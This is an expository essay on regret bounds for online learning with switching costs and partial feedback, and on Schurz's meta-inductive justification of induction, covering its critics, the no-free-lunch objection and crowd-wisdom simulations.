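The upper and lower bounds on regret under bandit feedback differed by a logarithmic factor until *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the rate. For a fixed number of models, regret grows as (T/log T)^(2/3), so keeping one model throughout each block is not the best policy.

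Gan's learner compares two candidate models in each block and switches between them at a random time. It compares the average losses over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds on either side of the switch, and weights these comparisons equally. Rounds next to the switch count most because they are in every comparison. Using J comparisons divides the upper bound on the variance from shared fluctuations by about J².

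Keeping a model for many rounds also makes the estimates less accurate if models that do badly in one round tend to do badly in nearby rounds. Gan offsets this with detours. At one random time in each block, the learner may briefly leave for a newly drawn model, with a probability equal to the loss it has just seen. When losses persist, leaving after a heavy loss avoids enough further loss to make up for the less accurate estimates. A block contains at most four switches, including those for a detour.

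For ten models and a million rounds, the rates without their constants are:

| Setting | Order of regret plus charges | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, charge of 1 | √(T ln K) | 1,500 |
| Bandit feedback, no charge | √(KT) | 3,200 |
| Bandit feedback, charge of 1, simple blocks | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Bandit feedback, charge of 1, Gan's method | K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/ln^(2/3)(2 + T/K) | 4,200 |

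Gan's proof multiplies the last expression by 310, so with ten models the proven limit falls below the number of rounds only after about two million rounds.

### How much feedback is enough

Many learners see the losses of some models besides the one they use, but not of all the models. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues classified every fixed feedback pattern of this kind. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret with switching costs stays at order √T exactly when, in every pair of models, at least one reveals the losses of both when it is used. They checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Lean.

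| What the learner sees | Without charges | With charges |
|---|---|---|
| All losses, whichever model it uses | √T | √T |
| Three models in a circle, each revealing its own loss and the next one's | √T | √T |
| Two models, one revealing both losses and the other neither | √T | √T |
| Three models, one revealing all losses and the others only their own | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Only the loss of the model in use | √T | T^(2/3) |
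| Nothing about one of the models, whichever it uses | T | T |

The fourth pattern fails because the learner learns nothing about either of the two less informative models by using the other. If they are the two best, the learner has to switch between them, or to another model, to find out which is better.

The third pattern shows how a learner can avoid the T^(2/3) rate. Suppose a factory can inspect every batch or ship without inspection. If it inspects, it learns what both policies would have lost; otherwise it learns nothing. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' learner normally ships unchecked, but in each round it starts a trial of inspection with a small probability κ. It continues the trial as long as inspection's total loss since the trial began is lower than that of shipping unchecked.

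A finished trial adds at most one unit of loss and two switches, however long it lasted. If inspection has become the better policy, a trial that starts at the right moment continues. Starting trials less often reduces switching charges but delays the discovery that inspection is better, and κ = 1/√T balances the two effects. With this setting, the learner starts at most about 32 trials on average in 1,000 rounds, which add at most about 95 in combined loss and switching charges.

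Their method for larger patterns has a weaker guarantee, of order √(T ln K) ln²(KT). For three models in a circle, this bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 14,000, even if we ignore its constant.

### Scoring unused models in the background

A learner can often avoid the disadvantage of bandit feedback by running the unused models on the same inputs and recording their predictions. This takes computing time but no switches, and it lets the learner use lazy sampling instead of switching models to make each comparison.

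Simulating the inactive controllers of a machine can greatly reduce regret. Earlier methods for choosing among K controllers used only the active controller's cost and had a regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) over T steps. Nakamura and colleagues reduced this to order √(T ln K) by simulating the others. For four controllers and 1,000 steps, the two expressions are about 159 and 37.

This works only if the learner can determine what would have happened under the other models. A shop can record the price an unused model would have set, but it doesn't see whether the customer would have paid it. The shop could estimate this by simulating customers, but the estimate would be only as good as the simulation's match to their real behaviour.

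A few extra observations that don't require switching may not help much either. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) found a phase transition in the best possible regret as a bandit learner receives more of them. A possible explanation is that finding the hidden model in Dekel and colleagues' construction takes on the order of T^(2/3) comparisons, or about 100 in 1,000 rounds, so a handful of extra ones replaces few switches.

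When background scoring is possible but takes a lot of computing, the learner can score only some of the models in each round. With eleven models, it can arrange them in a circle and score the one in use and the next five. For any two models, using one of them then reveals the losses of both, so the learner keeps the √T rate with about half the computing.

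## Which policy can be justified without assuming a regular world

Many of the guarantees for follow-the-leader assume that the losses come from a fixed source. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that it is circular to defend this kind of assumption by pointing out that the world has been regular so far, because that defence relies on the past to predict the future, which is the practice it is meant to justify.

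Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, uses an example from Wesley Salmon to show why a circular defence is worthless. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse can admit that this policy has always failed, and then use that same policy to conclude that it will succeed from now on.

### Doing as well as any rival

In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable, but he tried to prove that it succeeds whenever any method does. His rule estimates an event's long-run frequency by its frequency so far. If the frequency settles at a limit, the rule's estimates converge to that limit, and Reichenbach argued that no other rule can succeed if it never settles.

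Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that this last claim is false, because an event without a stable frequency can still be predictable. Suppose a light is off for one day, on for two, off for four, on for eight, and so on. The share of days with the light on swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict every day correctly. Logic alone also can't rule out a clairvoyant who would predict such events correctly.

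Reichenbach replied that induction would pick up on the clairvoyant's good record, but he never turned this idea into a precise policy. Gerhard Schurz did so in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), by separating two levels. Object-induction projects patterns in events, as when someone forecasts rain from past weather. Meta-induction relies on models according to their records, and the models can include scientists, horoscopes and clairvoyants. Schurz's justification of induction then has two steps:

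1. A mathematical proof shows that a suitable meta-inductive policy does at least about as well in the long run as any model whose predictions the learner can see, whatever the world is like.
2. Inductive models have predicted better than their rivals so far, so this policy now favours them.

The proof assumes nothing about the world, so the appeal to past success in the second step is no longer circular. But the conclusion is weaker than a claim that induction will work, because the learner may predict badly if every available model does.

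### Imitating the best model

The simplest meta-inductive policy is imitate-the-best, which *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* equates with follow-the-leader. In Schurz's version, the learner breaks ties by a fixed order of the models and switches only when another model becomes strictly better.

Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, state that following the best model so far is optimal if one model is strictly ahead of all the others from some round W on. In that case, the learner's average loss after n rounds is at most W/n above that model's. If W is 40, this bound is 0.04 after 1,000 rounds but 0.8 after 50. The learner can't tell from the record whether round W has passed, since the current leader may still be overtaken.

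If the leading model keeps changing, the policy can fail completely. Thorn and Schurz describe systematic deceivers, which predict wrongly whenever the learner imitates them and correctly at all other times. Deceivers react to the learner's choice, whereas the losses in the alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader follow a fixed pattern. With ten deceivers, the learner imitates each in turn and is wrong in every round, while each deceiver is right about 90% of the time. Schurz compares this to a stock market bubble.

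#### Switching only beyond a threshold

A learner can also require a margin before switching, as when switching is costly, but measure it in success rates (1 minus the average loss). It keeps its favourite model until another model's rate is higher by more than a threshold ε. If the best models' rates eventually stay within ε of each other, the learner stops switching, and its long-run success rate is at most ε below the best.

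Deceivers defeat this policy by letting their success rates swing a little further, just as an opponent defeats a fixed margin. With two deceivers and ε = 0.05, a learner who switches in round 1,000 is wrong for about 105 rounds before the old favourite is far enough ahead for the learner to switch back, and then the two deceivers swap roles.

Thorn and Schurz conclude that deceivers defeat every policy that relies on a single favourite in each round. A higher threshold therefore can't repair the first step of Schurz's argument.

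### Weighted meta-induction

Schurz's solution is to average the models' predictions. In his early version, each model's weight is proportional to how much better it has done than the learner so far, and a model that has done no better gets no weight. For K models and a convex loss between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss after n rounds is at most √(K/n) above the best model's.

According to *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, the version Schurz now favours uses exponential weights. It is Hedge with a learning rate of √(8 ln K/(n + 1)) after n rounds. The theorem behind it is Hedge's worst-case regret bound for a falling learning rate, which Schurz takes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. For any finite list of K models, any sequence of events and any convex loss between 0 and 1, the learner's average loss exceeds the best model's by at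 most

1.77√((ln K)/n).

The bound therefore also holds when deceivers produce the record. If two deceivers keep exchanging the lead, each deceiver's weight stays near ½. The learner then loses about ½ per round, which is no worse than the deceivers' average loss.

Some ways of weighting models by success lack this guarantee. Suppose one model is always right, another is right half the time, and the learner weights them by their success rates. The weights stay near two thirds and one third, so under the loss |p − y| the learner keeps losing about 0.17 per round. Schurz points out that such a policy never stops giving weight to inferior models, whereas exponential weighting shrinks their weights towards zero.

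### Predictions that cannot be averaged

The theorem doesn't apply directly if the learner has to answer yes or no. Schurz proves that no policy can be optimal in every possible world in that case, using the standard argument that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule. One of his two models always predicts yes and the other always predicts no.

If the learner draws an answer at random, using the weights as probabilities, the guarantee is restored for the expected loss. But the guarantee then requires that the event doesn't depend on the learner's draw. Schurz considers this assumption unacceptable in an answer to Hume, because it excludes some possible worlds from the start.

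He prefers a group of k learners who split their predictions in proportion to the models' weights. If the models that predict yes have 63% of the weight, six out of ten learners predict yes. The group's average success is within the usual bound plus a rounding error of at most 1/(2k), which is 0.05 for ten learners. This bound holds even against deceivers. An individual member can still do badly, so the guarantee covers each member only if they share the proceeds.

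Sterkenburg finds it simpler and more general to have a single learner output a probability, such as 63%. A probability is enough for a weather forecaster, but not for someone who must decide whether to evacuate a town.

*Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* recommends a weighted majority vote as a way to avoid random choice, and derives a regret of order √(T ln K) over T rounds from the vote's mistake bound. This regret bound can't hold for every sequence. Because the vote is deterministic, a sequence can be chosen that makes it wrong in every round, while one of two constant models that always predict opposite outcomes is right in at least half the rounds.

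### What the argument needs from induction's record

The second step requires more than a good record for induction. Sterkenburg treats science as a single model with rivals such as horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. Even if science has the highest weight of any model, its rivals may have more weight combined and pull the average towards a different prediction. Suppose science's average loss over 100 rounds is 0.05 lower than that of each of nine rivals. With Schurz's learning rate, science has about 48% of the weight. If the difference is 0.1, it has about 89%. The argument therefore works only if science has been far more successful than its rivals, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it has.

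Sterkenburg also points out that the argument justifies relying on science only for now. The learner follows science because its weight is high today, and a rival could overtake it later. This is weaker than justifying induction as a permanent policy, though he thinks it may be the closest anyone can get. It is enough for a forecaster who has to choose tomorrow's prediction.

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that the record doesn't justify even this much. He objects first that Schurz has no principled way to decide which models count as inductive, so nobody can check induction's record. His second objection uses a kind of model that Nelson Goodman made famous, such as one that predicts emeralds are green until tomorrow and blue afterwards. This model has the same record as ordinary induction, so it deserves the same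 weight, but it makes the opposite prediction about tomorrow's emerald.

Schurz would exclude such models for being needlessly complex. Bakshi replies that preferring simple models is itself an assumption about the world. Schurz has another answer, based on fixed share, whose guarantee covers sequences of models. A learner who tracks only the basic models therefore doesn't need to list combinations that switch between them, provided the switches become rare relative to the number of rounds.

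This answer protects the long-run guarantee, but it doesn't fully meet Bakshi's objection. Someone still has to decide which models are basic, and Schurz acknowledges that the choice depends on the language used to describe events. In a language with a single word for "green until tomorrow and blue afterwards", Goodman's model would look basic and ordinary induction would look like a combination.

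### Models that arrive later

In a second paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz's proof must also cover a growing list of models. New theories and new forms of fortune-telling keep appearing, so a policy that is optimal only for an earlier list is hard to defend.

Schurz handles this by giving each newcomer the learner's own past success for the rounds it missed, so the newcomer starts level with the learner. The bound keeps its form, with K now the number of models that have appeared so far, and it still goes to zero if K grows more slowly than exponentially. With one new model per round, the bound is about 0.15 after 1,000 rounds and 0.007 after a million. If the number of models doubles every 100 rounds, the bound never falls below about 0.15.

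The guarantee takes time to become useful. If an eleventh model arrives after 1,000 rounds, the theorem limits the learner's regret relative to that model to roughly 90. Even if the new model is always right, the learner could therefore ignore it for about 90 rounds without violating the guarantee.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch objection

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem that seems to contradict Schurz's result. If every possible sequence of yes-or-no events gets equal weight, all prediction methods that can't see the future have the same average error rate. Suppose an event has occurred on each of the last ten days. The event occurs on the eleventh day in one of the two possible continuations and not in the other, so either prediction is right in half the cases.

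Schurz replies that the equal weights already rule out learning. Under them, every event is like the toss of a fair coin, so even after ten occurrences in a row, the chance of an eleventh is ½. If every long-run frequency were equally likely instead, the chance would be 11/12. Wolpert answers that the theorem also holds for an average over all possible probability distributions. But weighting all the distributions equally also makes the chance of each next event ½, so Schurz thinks this is the same assumption applied to distributions.

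The two theorems are compatible. Schurz notes that Wolpert's equal weights assign a total probability of zero to the sequences on which weighted meta-induction does better in the long run than inferior policies, so these sequences do not affect the average. There are still infinitely many of them, and on Schurz's account they are the only worlds in which intelligent prediction could succeed.

The result also depends on the loss. Under squared loss, predicting ½ for a fair coin toss beats predicting 0 or 1, so averaging can help even when the past contains no information about the future.

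Wolpert's theorem is a reminder that the regret bound gives no reason to expect any model to predict well. Someone who believed all sequences were equally likely would have no reason to collect models' track records.

### A long-run guarantee and a short record

Long-run optimality alone does not determine what to predict tomorrow. Sterkenburg points out that a learner could make any predictions for the first million rounds, then switch to weighted meta-induction, and still be optimal in the long run. If long-run optimality were enough to justify a prediction, any prediction would be justified.

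Bounds for a finite number of rounds exclude such policies, but only once the bounds are small. For ten models, the limits on the learner's average excess loss are:

| Rounds | Early version, √(K/n) | Exponential version, 1.77√((ln K)/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |

After 50 rounds, a learner could be wrong 38 percentage points more often than the best model without violating the theorem. Even when Hedge is tuned for exactly 50 rounds, its guarantee allows a gap of up to 15 percentage points. An economist with 50 quarters of data can use Schurz's argument to reject policies that risk a disaster, but not to choose between two reasonable sets of weights.

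The bounds also don't determine which of the policies that satisfy them to use. In simulations that Schurz ran with Paul Thorn, the exponential version avoided large regrets better, while the early version discarded poor models faster and did better on regular sequences. A learner would need some reason to expect regularity before preferring the early version, and the argument was meant to avoid that assumption.

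Sterkenburg similarly thinks that accepting a looser worst-case limit on regret in return for less regret on easy data requires a reason to treat some possible histories as more likely or more relevant than others. Methods such as AdaHedge give up little in this trade, since their guarantee still holds in every world, only with a larger constant.

### When everyone imitates

A policy that is good for one learner may be bad for a group. In 1906, 787 visitors to an English livestock show guessed the weight of an ox. According to Francis Galton, the average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Such averages are accurate when individual errors cancel out, which happens less if people copy each other.

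Suppose 100 people make independent, unbiased guesses with a standard deviation of 10. Their average squared error is 100, but the expected squared error of their mean guess is only 1. If they all copy a member whose standard deviation is 5, each person's squared error falls to 25, but the group's rises to 25.

Thorn and Schurz tested this conflict in simulations, and Thorn repeated some of them in *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*. Each group had 10,000 members. In every round, members first judged independently, and the imitators then revised their answers using weighted meta-induction. In the runs described here, everyone could see everyone else's answers and track records.

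- **Yes-or-no questions, equally reliable members.** When independent members were right somewhat more than half the time, the majority was almost always right. Groups of imitators lost this advantage, because they tended to end up copying a single member who happened to have the best record.
- **Numerical questions, equally reliable members.** Imitation greatly reduced the average individual error but made the group's mean guess slightly less accurate.
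- **Yes-or-no questions, with 10% experts.** The experts erred 10% of the time and did not imitate. The imitators' error rates fell to about the same level, and the group's error was low too.

The third result shows that imitation can also help a group. If the other 90% of members judged independently and were wrong 60% of the time, only about 45% of all answers would be correct, and the majority would almost always be wrong. Copying the experts would prevent this.

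The simulations are simplified, since real people's errors are rarely independent to begin with, but the problem still matters to anyone who combines published forecasts. If every team submits a weighted average of the other teams' forecasts, the combined forecast contains less independent information than it would if each team submitted its own. A team can avoid this by using the average for its own decisions and submitting its independent forecast to the pool.

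### Novices and disagreeing experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who lacks the knowledge to judge two disagreeing experts' arguments can decide which expert to trust. He thought track records might be the best evidence available, but noted that they don't give a way to settle every case.

*Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice* (Herrmann, 2022) proposes weighted averaging, so that the novice doesn't have to choose an expert. Suppose two economists have each made 20 forecasts of whether inflation will rise, with total losses of 5 and 7. With Hedge's recommended learning rate for 20 rounds, about 0.53, the better economist gets 74% of the weight. If that economist now puts the probability of a rise at 80% and the other puts it at 30%, the novice's forecast is 67%. Over the 20 rounds, the novice's average loss is at most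 0.13 above the better economist's.

Herrmann also considers policymakers, who need a method that rival political groups will accept. Each group can expect its own experts to gain influence if they are as accurate as it believes, so no group has to concede in advance that another group's experts are better.

The method works only if the novice sees every expert's forecast before deciding, the questions form a series, and the novice can check the answers afterwards. Someone watching two mathematicians disagree about a proof can't score either of them unless a reliable computer program can check their work. Inflation and weather forecasts meet these conditions. A dispute about whether a new treaty will prevent a war probably doesn't, since the experts have no record on that question and the answer may come too late to use.
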